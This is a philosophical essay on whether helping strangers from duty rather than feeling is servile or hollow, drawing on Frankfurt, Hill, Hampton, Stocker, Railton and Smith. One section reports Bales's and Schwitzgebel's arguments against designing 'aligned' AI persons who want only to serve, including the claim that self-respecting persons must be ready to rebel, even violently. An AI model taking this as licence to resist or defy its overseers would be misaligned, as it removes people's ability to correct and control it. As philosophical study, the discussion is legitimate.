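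But the account seems to excuse the husband too easily, since he may not value himself as a husband. G. A. Cohen, in a comment in the same book, raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and feels as bound by it as any nurse feels by the duties of nursing. Korsgaard accepted that the code obliges him in a sense, but argued that enough reflection would lead him to give it up. On her view, people need particular identities only because they are human beings, who cannot act without reasons. So anyone who values a particular identity must also value their own humanity, and she argued that they must then value the humanity of others.

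The last step is the difficult one, because the husband could think that his humanity matters to him and that his wife's matters to her. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, and that we constantly treat other people's reasons as having some claim on us. If a student calls my name in the street, I stop. But I could stop because I like my students, so the example doesn't show that a husband who doesn't like his wife would treat her reasons the same way. Nagel's argument has the same gap between "my pain matters" and "pain matters".

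### Shinger, Shcanlon and the ideal agent

Some philosophers accept Williams's link between reasons and good deliberation but hope that good deliberation would lead everyone to the same conclusions. Michael Smith, whose criticism of people who want to do right as such prompted Lillehammer's essay, defended this hope in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concedes that his argument for it failed.

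He explains the failure with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers. Each makes his own beliefs as coherent as he can, studies the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian with a utilitarian's desires, and Shcanlon does not. To say that one of them started from better premises, we would already have to know what is worth wanting. The example gives us reason to doubt that people will agree about premise 4 if they think hard enough.

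Smith's new argument starts from the idea that an agent is a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some kinds of thing have their own standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for example, feeds successfully off its host. Likewise, an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances changed. This is threatened by the agent's own desires, which may lead it to sabotage what it will want later, and by other agents, who may get in its way. Smith argues that these threats are smallest where all agents want everyone to have the knowledge and abilities they need to get what they want, and want not to interfere with one another. He concludes that an ideal agent has these two desires, and that we all therefore have a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else we want.

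The argument may establish less than Smith wants. My plans are safer if *other* people want to help me, but my wanting to help them makes their plans safer, not mine. Smith responds by making life among other ideal agents part of the ideal. The bad husband could admire such a community and still ask why he should behave as if he lived in it. Smith would say that he is then open to criticism as an agent, but he might be as indifferent to that as he is to his wife. Smith also accepts that the argument is very vague about how much help we owe, and leaves some of the details to rules that communities agree on.

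In Smith's theory, ideal agents have self-control, so if they judge that they have most reason to do something but don't want to, they can make themselves want to. His example is a person who pinches himself until he wants to do what he judges best. A monthly payment does something similar with less pain, because Clara has to overcome her reluctance only once.

### Making helium

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether someone could understand everything about what they ought to do and still find nothing in it to care about. He imagines that future philosophers prove conclusively that we ought, above all else, to make as much helium as possible. People understand the proof, helium, and everything else, but they don't care about making it. Some carry on with their games and love affairs. Others start making helium purely because it is right, and perhaps try to bring up their children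 to like it.

Carlsmith compares three views of whether this could happen. On what he calls externalist realism, it could, because what we ought to do doesn't depend on what we care about, and even perfect understanding might not make us care about it. On internalist realism, what we ought to do is also independent of our concerns, but anyone who fully understood it would come to care. If helium were the highest good, patient explanation would eventually let us see what was good about it. On internalist anti-realism, what we ought to do depends on what we would care about if we understood everything, so people who would never be drawn to helium have no duty to make it.

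The last two views have problems. Internalist realists have trouble explaining how a fact could change the desires of anyone who grasped it, whatever they wanted before, which is Hume's old difficulty. Internalist anti-realists seem to have to say that an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips, and would still want only paperclips after learning everything, ought to make paperclips even if that means killing somebody. But Carlsmith thinks both views have an advantage over externalist realism. On either view, a person who can't yet see the point of their duty can expect that a wiser version of themselves would see it, whereas an externalist may have to serve forever a value that always seems to come from outside them.

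This is alienation, which means being governed by a value that one cannot see as worth caring about. Clara's trouble is different. She knows what the money is for and can easily see why someone would care whether a child starves, but she doesn't feel that concern herself. If a long chain of reasoning persuades someone to spend their life protecting insects, but they can't see what is bad about an insect's death, they are more like the people making helium. They might still hope to understand later. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine a discovery that would prove helium to be the highest good without also making it somewhat appealing.

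### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding to do it

Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even complete knowledge of what we ought to do would not settle what to do. He asks us to grant that there are facts about what people ought to do and that we know many of them. There are also facts about what people ought to do by some rival standard, which he calls "ought-twin". Suppose Clara knows that she ought to give the money and ought-twin to keep it. She still has to decide which standard to follow. She ought to follow "ought", but that does not settle the question, because she also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

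Foot had made this point about etiquette, and Clarke-Doane extends it to every kind of "ought", including what one ought to do all things considered. He claims that the facts don't settle what Clara is to do. This differs from Hume's claim that beliefs don't move people, since Clara might be able to act on either standard.

One reply is that "ought" refers to something more basic in the structure of reality than "ought-twin" does. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods. One community likes foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word marks a more basic distinction, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste. A more direct reply is that knowing what one ought to do is the same as having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a further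 fact, there will be a rival kind of settling, and the same question arises again. If it expresses a commitment to act, then the question was closed by the commitment rather than the knowledge.

One might object that "ought-twin" is a trick, since nobody feels moved by it. When most people conclude that they ought to do something, all things considered, the only question left is whether they will manage it. Clarke-Doane can reply that this sense of the matter being settled is a sign that they have also decided what to do, which usually happens at the same moment. But someone can accept Singer's conclusion in a seminar, find no fault in it and go home without having decided anything.

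If Clarke-Doane is right, the argument alone did not make Clara give. After reading it and agreeing with it, she still had to decide to set up the payment. That makes it harder to describe her as trapped by the argument, although people can also regret a decision and feel unable to undo it. Clarke-Doane adds that a person may not even need to know what they ought to do before deciding. Someone beside a pond can see that a child is drowning, is within reach and will otherwise die, and decide to wade in without first working out whether a rescue would be good.

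## Servility and self-respect, 1971 to now

Clara chose to set up her payment, but a choice can be less free than it looks. A wife who always does what her husband wants also makes choices. To tell whether Clara is subjugated, we need to know what makes a motive a person's own. Since 1971, philosophers have tested their answers against cases involving addicts, soldiers, exhausted mothers and imaginary robots. The hardest cases are those who want to serve.

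### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares three drug addicts. The first wants the drug but wants not to want it, and he takes it because the craving is too strong. The second doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is pleased with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. All three take the drug because they want it, but Frankfurt holds that the first takes it against his will.

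The unwilling addict has a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one they act on, and he thinks only creatures with such volitions are persons. *frankfurt ii*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, includes the objection that this is a bit stipulative, since an adult without them would surely still be a person. The distinction still helps with donors. If Anna's compassion makes her give against her better judgement, and she wishes it didn't, she is like the unwilling addict.

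Clara can be in the opposite position. Suppose someone offers her a pill that would stop thoughts about duty from moving her and let her spend the money on holidays without qualms. If she refuses because she wants to remain someone a good argument can move, she endorses her motive, and she can do so without feeling any warmth towards the strangers. On Frankfurt's account she still needs a desire, but it is about herself.

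The American philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it has no obvious authority to settle where the person stands. Clara may want duty to move her only because a strict school taught her to want this, and she may dislike this about herself. We would then have to ask about a desire concerning that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one of their ordinary desires. Watson replied, in a passage that Peeters quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that this only cuts the series off arbitrarily. He thought we should ask what people value. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath sees nothing good in doing it, whereas Clara sees a great deal of good in feeding people.

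Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and explained it with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the checking, and never finish. But it isn't arbitrary to stop once they are confident that further checks would give the same result. In the same way, Clara can stop asking whether she approves of her motives when she has no real doubt about what she would conclude. Frankfurt later added that someone can endorse a motive without any extra act of approval, by being satisfied with it and having no interest in changing.

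This answers the regress, as Peeters agrees, though he thinks it fails to explain what makes someone a person. The comparison with arithmetic also suggests a different problem, since a child who learned the wrong multiplication table will get the same wrong answer however often she checks. If an upbringing shaped both a woman's desires and the standards by which she judges them, her approval may be just as steady and uninformative.

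### What Clara cannot bring herself to do

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt turned from desires to caring. A desire can be momentary, but people who care about something guide their conduct by it over time and lose something themselves when it goes badly. He also thought that caring about a thing makes it important to us, even if it wasn't before.

People can care about something so much that some actions become impossible for them. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity, and his example is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther had the strength to walk away and knew how to recant, but he could not bring himself to do either. Unlike the unwilling addict, he did not want to be able to overcome this inability.

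Stirner thought that an idea a person cannot drop has enslaved them, but on Frankfurt's view it may be the clearest sign of who they are. Suppose that in a bad year Clara opens her bank's website to cancel the payment and finds that she can't. The payment would be the same whatever stopped her. If she would be ashamed to be someone who could cancel it, her inability comes from what she cares about. If she wishes she had never read the essay, it is closer to a phobia.

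Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* (2004) describes love as mainly a matter of the will, a concern for the good of the beloved for its own sake, which a person can have while feeling little warmth. So a cool temperament wouldn't prevent Clara from caring. But Frankfurt also says that love is for a particular individual whom nobody else can replace. Someone devoted to the poor in general would be content to help a different poor person, so this devotion isn't love in his sense. Neither Anna's giving nor Clara's expresses such love, since neither woman knows whom her money reaches.

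Frankfurt put few limits on what people can care about, so a man who devotes himself wholeheartedly to a tyrant and can't bring himself to disobey passes Frankfurt's tests just as Luther does.

### Hill's three servile people

*Servility and self-respect* (Hill 1991, first published in 1973) begins with a puzzle about servile people. Many of us feel that servility is a vice, as arrogance is. Yet if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, we seem to have no right to complain.

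Hill describes three characters. The one he calls the Uncle Tom is a Black man who makes way for white people, accepts it when less qualified whites get his job and is grateful for whatever his employers allow him. The Self-Deprecator is so conscious of his failures that he lets others take advantage of him and thinks he deserves no better. The Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his friends and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy and takes pride in serving him.

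According to Hill, the fault in these people is that they either don't understand that they have the same basic rights as everyone else or don't value those rights enough. The Self-Deprecator may be correct about all his failures, but he is mistaken in thinking that he has to earn decent treatment, because basic rights don't depend on merit. Hill also adapts an argument from Kant to explain why other people may object to servility. The moral law gives rights to everyone, so a person who disregards their own rights fails to respect that law.

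This diagnosis allows for sacrifice. Someone who understands her rights can waive one for a good reason, as when a tired nurse gives up her day off because the ward is short of staff. But the diagnosis is incomplete, as Hill (2012) acknowledges in *Self-respect reconsidered*, because people can also respect themselves for particular qualities and achievements, and someone can lack that kind of self-respect without misunderstanding their rights. Hill came to think that self-respect also involves having standards of one's own and living up to them. An artist who ruins his best painting to please buyers loses self-respect even though he knows his rights. If Clara came to believe that she ought to give and then stopped because her friends teased her, she might lose self-respect in the same way.

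To find out whether Clara is servile, we could ask her whether someone in her old position ought to help her if she lost her job and fell seriously ill. If she says yes, she counts herself as one person among equals, which is how Singer counts her. If she thinks her own suffering would give nobody a reason to help, she is servile, even though nobody is giving her orders. A donor who follows Singer's stronger principle and lives on very little could still pass this test. Her life would be hard, and Rand would call it a waste, but she would be asking of herself only what she would ask of anyone. A warm-hearted donor who gives much less might fail if she is used to thinking that other people's troubles come first.

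### Serving a person's wishes and serving their good

The Deferential Wife is a problem for the view that people govern themselves when their real self is in charge. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett points out that if nobody threatens her and she has decent alternatives, her deference may be as deep a part of her as anything else. She may have thought about it, approved of it and fitted it into her view of what a wife should be. Some philosophers reply that she lacks autonomy because her values are false. But countries can govern themselves badly, and people presumably can too, so these philosophers need a further argument to show that a woman with false values isn't governing herself.

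Garnett solves the problem by looking at the wife's relation to her husband. To defer to someone, in his sense, is to treat the mere fact that they want something, *whatever it is*, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. A robber's victim is in a similar position, since the victim would have just as much reason to comply if the robber demanded a ring instead of a wallet, or told the victim to stand on one leg. The wife treats her husband's wishes in the same way, though she has no gun pointed at her.

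Taking expert advice is different. Suppose a doctor recommends one medicine, and her patient then sees an email on her screen where she admits that she hates him and that another medicine would be better for him. If he trusts her expertise, he will take the other medicine, because he was following her judgement about his health, not her wishes. Care is different from deference too. A daughter might invite her difficult old father to live with her simply because he wants it, or because she thinks it would be best for him. If he would be better off in a nursing home, obedience would still lead her to take him in, but love would not.

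Clara acts on an argument rather than on anyone's wishes. She gives because people need food. If the charity's director told her to wear a red hat on Tuesdays, she would ask what good it would do. She would be in the wife's position if she did whatever the leaders of a charitable movement wanted simply because they wanted it, even if they only ever wanted good things. Such deference can be hard to notice, since a deferential person may be skilled at finding independent reasons for whatever the other person wants.

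Garnett describes the wife as "autonomously nonautonomous", meaning that she has freely chosen a life in which she makes fewer decisions for herself. He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists in wartime and then has to obey orders. This description is better than calling the wife simply free or unfree. It also explains why her gladness doesn't remove the worry, since her husband's wishes still settle what she does, even though she wants them to.

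Garnett imagines a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's good far above her own but may defy his wishes, for instance by refusing to buy his cigarettes. He thinks she need not lack autonomy, because the devoted parent of a baby acts in much the same way. But a helper who serves nobody's will can still be badly treated. The wife and her husband both look after his interests and nobody looks after hers, which is unjust, and he exploits her if he accepts it.

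### Remembering what it was like to care

The American philosopher of education Nel Noddings based an ethics on the kind of attention that parents give their children. In *Caring* (1984), she distinguished natural caring from ethical caring. A mother who gets up for a crying baby because she wants to comfort it is caring naturally. On another night she may be exhausted and feel only that she must get up. Noddings thought that the mother can then care ethically, by drawing on memories of caring for others and of being cared for herself, and on her wish to remain a person who cares.

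Kant gave the grieving man's act a worth that sympathetic acts lack, but Noddings reversed this ranking. She thought that ethical caring depends on natural caring and exists to restore it, much as someone might keep writing to a friend during a dull stretch of the friendship. On her view, the grieving man can help others now partly because he remembers being moved by them. Her view also explains how an unwelcome "I must" can be a person's own, since it comes from an ideal of herself that she values, as Korsgaard's obligations come from an identity.

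But in 1984 Noddings did not think she was obliged to care for starving children on another continent. She thought caring is complete only when the other person receives it and responds, and she could not reach those children without neglecting people she already had obligations to. So on her account, Clara's payment is not ethical caring, and perhaps not caring at all. Yet a child can eat the food whether or not Clara hears about it, and the child's need doesn't seem to depend on whether the child responds. Noddings's account explains how people keep a relationship going through bad times better than it explains what we owe to strangers.

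Critics also worried about the carer. Sarah Lucia Hoagland objected that Noddings had modelled ethics on unequal relationships in which one person gives and the other mostly receives. Noddings did allow carers to look after themselves so that they could continue to care, but this justifies self-care only by its usefulness to others.

### Hampton's exhausted mother

In *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, the American philosopher Jean Hampton (1993) asks when caring for others becomes wrong. She describes a woman she calls Terry, who was at home with two unruly boys of three and five while pregnant with twins. One twin died in the fourth month of the pregnancy, and the other was born at six months with many medical problems. Terry's husband worked long hours at a law firm and left her nearly all the housework and childcare, although she was visibly worn out. When Hampton criticised him, a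 friend got upset and said that it was a good marriage, and that women like herself and Terry accepted that they should do most of this work.

If the friend was right, Terry approved of what she was doing and did it for people she loved, so she would pass Frankfurt's tests. Hampton still thinks something was wrong. Part of her reason is that exhaustion can harm the people a carer is trying to help, and she notes that airlines have to tell parents to put on their own oxygen masks before their children's. But her main point is that Terry also mattered for her own sake.

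Matravers sets out Hampton's criteria for self-respect and authentic service in *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, a review of her collected essays. Moral self-respect requires a proper sense of your own worth as an equal, of what human beings need to flourish, and of what you in particular need. A choice to serve others is authentic only if it is consistent with what we take to be the objective needs of human beings and leaves room for activities through which you express and define yourself. For Hampton, developing yourself is a moral requirement, so unbalanced self-sacrifice is wrong even when the person making it doesn't mind.

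Clara, who gives away a tenth of her income, easily meets these conditions. Someone who follows Singer's stronger principle might not, if it leaves them no time for anything except earning money and giving it away. Such a donor could reply that giving is how they express themselves, and for a few people this may be true, which makes the criteria hard to apply. Matravers reports that Hampton knew it is easier to distinguish the exploited carer from the authentic one in theory than in practice.

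In a note, Hampton agrees with Kant that morality requires us to serve others despite our own interests. But she finds such service commendable only if it has the right connection to the person's conception of himself as well as to his will. The grieving man can meet this condition if he still thinks of himself as a friend of humanity. Clara meets it if she understands herself as someone who responds to other people's needs. If she thinks of her payment as she thinks of her water bill, she wills it, but it has little to do with how she sees herself.

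Another of Hampton's notes is less favourable to Clara. Hampton says that nobody has to befriend everyone, but that we all seem to be required to have the sense of connection with fellow human beings that rescuers have felt. Clara may think that a refugee is as real and as important as she is. Hampton does not say in the note whether this belief is enough for connection or whether connection also requires feeling.

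A person's self-conception can also be part of the problem. Terry may have thought of herself as a wife and mother whose job was to do everything, in which case her service fit her idea of who she was very well. This is presumably why Hampton includes objective needs among her criteria. She also reports Korsgaard's suggestion that when women and Black Americans began to demand equal rights, others felt threatened and encouraged servile ideas of morality to keep these groups subordinate. That is a guess about history, and it wouldn't show that any particular duty is false. But it gives people from such groups a reason to re-examine a morality that suits everyone except them.

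### Raised to serve

Suppose Dora's parents decided before she was born that she would look after them. They praised her when she was useful, ignored her otherwise and discouraged her from making friends. At fifty she runs their house and loves doing it. She approves of her devotion, cannot imagine leaving and would refuse a pill that made her want to. Feminist philosophers discuss cases like hers under the heading of deformed desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* has a section on the topic.

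Dora will pass any test based on her present desires or on her approval of them. Some recent philosophers have studied a purer version of the case, in which the training was there from the start. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines future artificial intelligence systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as people and want only to serve human beings. They enjoy serving, never have to do anything wrong and may leave whenever they like. He argues that, other things being equal, we should not create them, because creating them would impair their autonomy.

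One of Bales's arguments concerns what these servants desire. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean floor, and to cook because a human wants to eat. All its aims derive from someone else's, so it has no independent standpoint from which to value itself. Bales appeals to the Deferential Wife, who at least keeps some wishes of her own.

His other argument concerns how a being came to have its desires. In an example from Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is a relaxed one, until the dean hypnotises Beth and gives her a mind just like Ann's. Their desires are now the same, but it is natural to think only Ann's are her own. On Mele's account, a desire that somebody implants in a new being is illegitimate if that being could never in practice get rid of it. Bales prefers to say that the makers show disrespect when they create someone as a tool for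 their own wishes.

The best reply is that every desire has a cause, and that we all have some desires we can't get rid of. Nobody chose to want food or warmth. Steve Petersen, who has defended designing artificial servants, points out that people bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and hardly anyone thinks this wronged the dogs. Bales answers that labradors are simpler creatures and want plenty of other things. Humans, too, have many desires that they can revise or that they developed for themselves. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the objection. The main problem is now that the willing servant has nothing else by which to judge its desire to serve, rather than that someone gave it that desire.

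In a footnote, Bales says that he would also object to building artificial beings that desired to promote the good, because they would be "mere hammers in the hands of morality". Someone who had raised Clara from birth to want only to do her duty would have done much the same to her. But Clara had an ordinary life before she read the essay, and she still has one.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects that the servant lacks self-respect. His main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who was designed to be devoted to a sick girl. She ends up in a junkyard, looking back contentedly on her service. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity. He also cites the talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that cheerfully recommends cuts of its own body to diners, then goes off to shoot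 itself.

He argues that recognising one's own worth is good in itself. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and believed that each of them deserved respect, it would be odd to notice that one of them was you and decide that you alone did not. He admits that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, may disagree, because a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure.

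A defender of Ishiguro's robot could say that she knows her own worth and still puts Josie first, as many parents put their children first. Schwitzgebel replies that a person's self-respect shows in which sacrifices they refuse. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child's life may be admirable, but doing so to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. Someone who would always sacrifice herself, however small the benefit to others, gives her own life no weight. He contrasts her with Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. Cam likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He serves people all day, but he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody wanted it.

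Schwitzgebel goes further and says that self-respecting persons must be ready to rebel, even violently, if others treat them badly enough. A pacifist is a good counterexample to the claim about violence. She may refuse on principle to hurt anyone, even people who beat her, and have as much self-respect as they do. But she can still refuse to obey them and tell them they are wronging her, which neither the cow nor Ishiguro's robot would do.

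To apply this to Dora, suppose she needs a heart operation on the day her parents want a lift to a wedding. If she tells them to take a taxi, she may be a devoted daughter with an odd upbringing, but if she happily cancels the operation, her happiness is part of what is wrong.

### Approval that could have gone the other way

Wanting to help is not enough to make a helper free. Anna wants to help even when her compassion drives her against her better judgement, and the Deferential Wife wants to help but does whatever another person wishes. A helper can also be free without wanting the recipients' good, since Clara can approve of being moved by duty, count herself as an equal and take orders from nobody. A follower of Frankfurt will insist that she still desires to be moved by duty, and a follower of Watson will say that her values are enough. On either view, critics are wrong to infer that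 she is subjugated because she feels nothing for the strangers.

Dora's case is harder. If people are subjugated only when something they don't endorse governs them, she is servile but not subjugated, because she endorses her service completely. But her approval tells us little, because her parents arranged things so that she could hardly have reached any other conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that artificial persons should have a long period to explore their values, and perhaps reject those of their makers, before they commit to serving anyone. The same condition seems right for human beings. A person's approval counts for more if she has lived among people who think differently, has wanted other things, and could have decided against the motive she now approves of.

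By this standard, Clara is freer than many people whose kindness came from their upbringing. She met the argument as an adult and could have rejected it. The case would be less clear if she had heard it at fifteen from a teacher she adored, in a school where everyone she liked had already pledged a tenth of their future income.

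## Whether help from duty is hollow, 1976 to now

Even if Clara approves of her motive and takes orders from nobody, her help could still be hollow. Since 1976, philosophers have discussed this charge mainly through examples of friends and married couples, where a lack of care seems most damaging. They have also asked whether good people want to do right as such, which matters for helping strangers too.

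### The hospital visitor

The best-known example comes from Michael Stocker's *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976). You are in hospital, recovering from a long illness, and you are bored and restless when a friend visits you again. He has come all the way across town to cheer you up, and you tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he only tries to do his duty. You take this for modesty, but as you talk it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and was easier to cheer up, and not because you are friends.

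Most people would be disappointed by such a visit, and Stocker thinks it also lacks moral merit. His argument starts with a man who cares only about his own pleasure. Love is among the greatest pleasures, so this man has good reason to want it. He can take a woman to dinner and talk to her all evening, but to love her he would have to care about her for her own sake. To him she is a source of pleasure that any equally good source could replace. So he can't have the pleasures of love while he seeks only pleasure.

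Stocker thinks the same problem affects most modern moral theories:

1. Love and friendship exist only where people have certain motives.
2. The motive they need is concern for a particular person, for that person's own sake.
3. Someone who acts in order to produce the most good, or to do their duty, is not acting from that concern.
4. So people who always acted on the reasons that these theories give could not love anyone or be anyone's friend.
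5. To have these goods, they would have to act from motives that differ from their reasons.

Stocker called this split between reasons and motives "moral schizophrenia". He considered it a serious defect in a theory because he thought harmony between what we value and what moves us was a mark of a good life.

The third step is weaker for duty than for pleasure. Stocker discusses egoism and utilitarianism at length but dismisses duty-based theories in a sentence, so his case against them rests mostly on the hospital example. A visitor might think he has a duty to *this* patient because they are old friends. She would then be irreplaceable to him, at least as far as this duty goes, but she would still be missing something, since she presumably hoped that he liked her and was worried about her.

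Motives also affect what people can believe about each other. In another of Stocker's examples, a psychiatrist tells a confined patient he will be released "very soon". The patient then learns that the psychiatrist says whatever he thinks is good for patients to hear. They can keep talking, but it is hardly a conversation any more. If the dutiful visitor says he enjoyed the afternoon, you may similarly wonder whether he said so out of a duty to cheer up the sick.

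The visitor may lack something other than a warm feeling. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that Stocker elsewhere denied that acting for a friend's sake requires warmth. A reserved man who crosses town because his friend is lonely has come for her sake, even if he feels mostly tired when he arrives. So a helper's lack of warmth is poor evidence that the help is hollow.

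### One thought too many

Bernard Williams used the example of a rescue to object to impartial moral theories. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A defender of impartial morality might say that he may save her because morality permits people in such situations to favour their wives. Williams thought that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife.

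Williams objected to a man's thought that saving his wife is permissible, because it suggests that her being his wife was not enough to move him. As Woodcock notes, the number of thoughts can't be the problem. If the man thought "that's my wife, and the current is weaker on the left," he would also have two thoughts, and she would be glad of both.

In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf raised a related worry about people who are as morally good as possible. Most of the essay concerns what such people would miss in life, but part of it concerns their motives. Wolf thought a person could sensibly be passionate about a concrete goal, including a moral one (curing malaria, for example), but that "[m]orality itself does not seem to be a suitable object of passion".

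Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, thinks this picture is unattractive in large part because of other faults. People who announce that they are on a moral mission often have strange beliefs about what is right, or care more about their image than about how they affect others. If Clara has sensible beliefs and tells nobody about her monthly payment, her wish to do right needn't make her fanatical or tiresome.

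### Duty in the background

Followers of Kant answered these examples by arguing that a motive can prompt an action, or stay in the background and stop one if needed. In 1981, Barbara Herman imagined someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night and feels moved to help. Sympathy alone would lead this helper to assist a thief. Someone who also cared about acting rightly would notice the problem and hold back.

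Herman called duty in this role a limiting condition, and Marcia Baron defended a similar idea in 1984 as secondary motivation. The hospital visitor could come because he is fond of the patient, but he would have stayed home if visiting her meant leaving a small child alone. Most afternoons he would not think about duty at all. This allows a warm person to be conscientious as well, but it helps little with Clara's case, because duty is what prompts her to act.

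Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gave a version for people who judge actions by their consequences. In his first example, John seems a model husband to Anne. When a friend praises him, John says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that nobody knows Anne's needs better than he does. He adds that he is so fond of her that it is no great burden. In the second example, Lisa's oldest friend, Helen, has helped her through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it, that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her, and that they had agreed to stick together.

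John and Helen both feel affection, yet their answers are unsettling. John mentions his affection only to explain why the work is easy, and Anne might have hoped that he did it for her sake. Helen's answer seems less cold, since returning favours and keeping promises are normal in friendship. But Lisa may also have hoped to hear that Helen was worried about her.

Railton prefers a third husband, Juan, who says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan says that close relationships make the world better, and that nobody could have one if everybody kept asking who was in greatest need. He also accepts that family can't always come first. Juan usually acts from love, without thinking about whether he is doing right, but he would live differently if he came to believe his way of life was morally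 indefensible.

The drawback of Juan's approach shows when he and Linda are working in different cities. Linda is unhappy, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allows that the trip may be the wrong act, judged by its results. But it comes from a love that Juan has good reason to keep, even if he judges his whole life by the good it does.

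### Whether the check is itself a thought too many

Linda might worry about a husband who would change his life if the moral argument turned out differently. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that keeping the principle in the background doesn't solve the problem, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose a colleague is delightful company but would stop seeing you the day you left the firm. You would hesitate to call him a friend, even if he never thought about the firm when you had lunch together.

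But nobody should want a friend whose loyalty is unconditional. Woodcock points out that Stocker himself accepted such limits. Carbonell changes Williams's case so that the man can reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children and drowning them. In that case he ought to ask whether he may save her, and she might well want him to ask.

Linda can fairly object if Juan would leave her too readily. He can reasonably be willing to leave if staying meant covering up a murder. But if he would leave as soon as he could do slightly more good elsewhere, she has good reason to feel insecure, however sincerely he loves her in the meantime.

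She might also mind how often he checks. Woodcock borrows a distinction from Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan between benefits we miss if we aim at them directly and benefits we lose if we merely monitor whether we are getting them. Friendship seems to be both kinds. A man who acts from pure affection all week, but reviews every Sunday evening whether the friendship is still worth the effort, has already damaged it. Checking only when something goes badly wrong avoids most of this damage.

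But a demanding morality would set off the alarm constantly. If the hospital visitor considered a single afternoon in isolation, he would probably conclude from his principles that he should go to a children's hospital instead. According to Woodcock, the problem would disappear if our friends needed help as much as strangers do, but they usually don't. He concludes that Stocker has not refuted modern moral theories, because a split between reasons and everyday motives need not be a disorder. Stocker did find a real psychological difficulty that people who accept demanding principles have to manage.

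### The voter who changes his mind

None of this settles whether Clara's motive is itself flawed. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that it is. His target was externalism, the view that moral judgements move people only with the help of a separate desire, but his argument includes a claim about what good people want.

Suppose you have always voted for the libertarians and thought it right to do so. A friend persuades you that the values you were voting for are mistaken, and that you should vote for the social democrats. If you are good and strong-willed, you will now be moved to vote for them. As Lillehammer and others reconstruct it, the argument continues roughly like this:

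1. When good and strong-willed people change their moral judgements, their motives reliably change as well.
2. Externalists need a separate desire to explain this.
3. It can't be a desire to vote for the social democrats, because you didn't have one before.
4. So it must be a standing desire to do whatever is right.
5. You would then want to vote for the social democrats only as a way of doing right.
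6. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and families. Caring only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".
7. So externalists misdescribe good people.

Smith thought that a moral judgement itself gives a rational person a new, direct desire to act on it. On his view, a good person convinced by Singer would want to help the starving directly, not because of a general wish to do right. In step 6, he criticises the kind of motive Clara has.

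To support that step, Smith uses Williams's example of a husband who ought to care about his wife directly. Lillehammer objects that this husband has not changed his mind about anything. Even if the husband's love should come first, a voter who gave up his political principles an hour ago might need time to care about his new ones.

### When the two desires work together

Smith's critics mostly agree that it would be bad to care about nothing except doing right. But they deny that externalists have to describe good people this way, since someone can want to do right and also care directly about other people. Carbonell points out that Williams's husband has two thoughts, one about his wife and one about permission, whereas the person Smith describes has only the second. If the husband's love would have been enough to make him dive in, checking that it is permitted can just show that he is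 careful.

The wish to do right is most useful when direct care is missing or would lead a person to do wrong. Lillehammer imagines a father who discovers that his son is a murderer. If the father goes to the police, the state will execute his son, and if he stays silent, nobody will find out. He judges that he ought to go, and he goes. It would be strange to think less of him for having no direct desire to send his son to his death, and we would probably think less of him if he had one.

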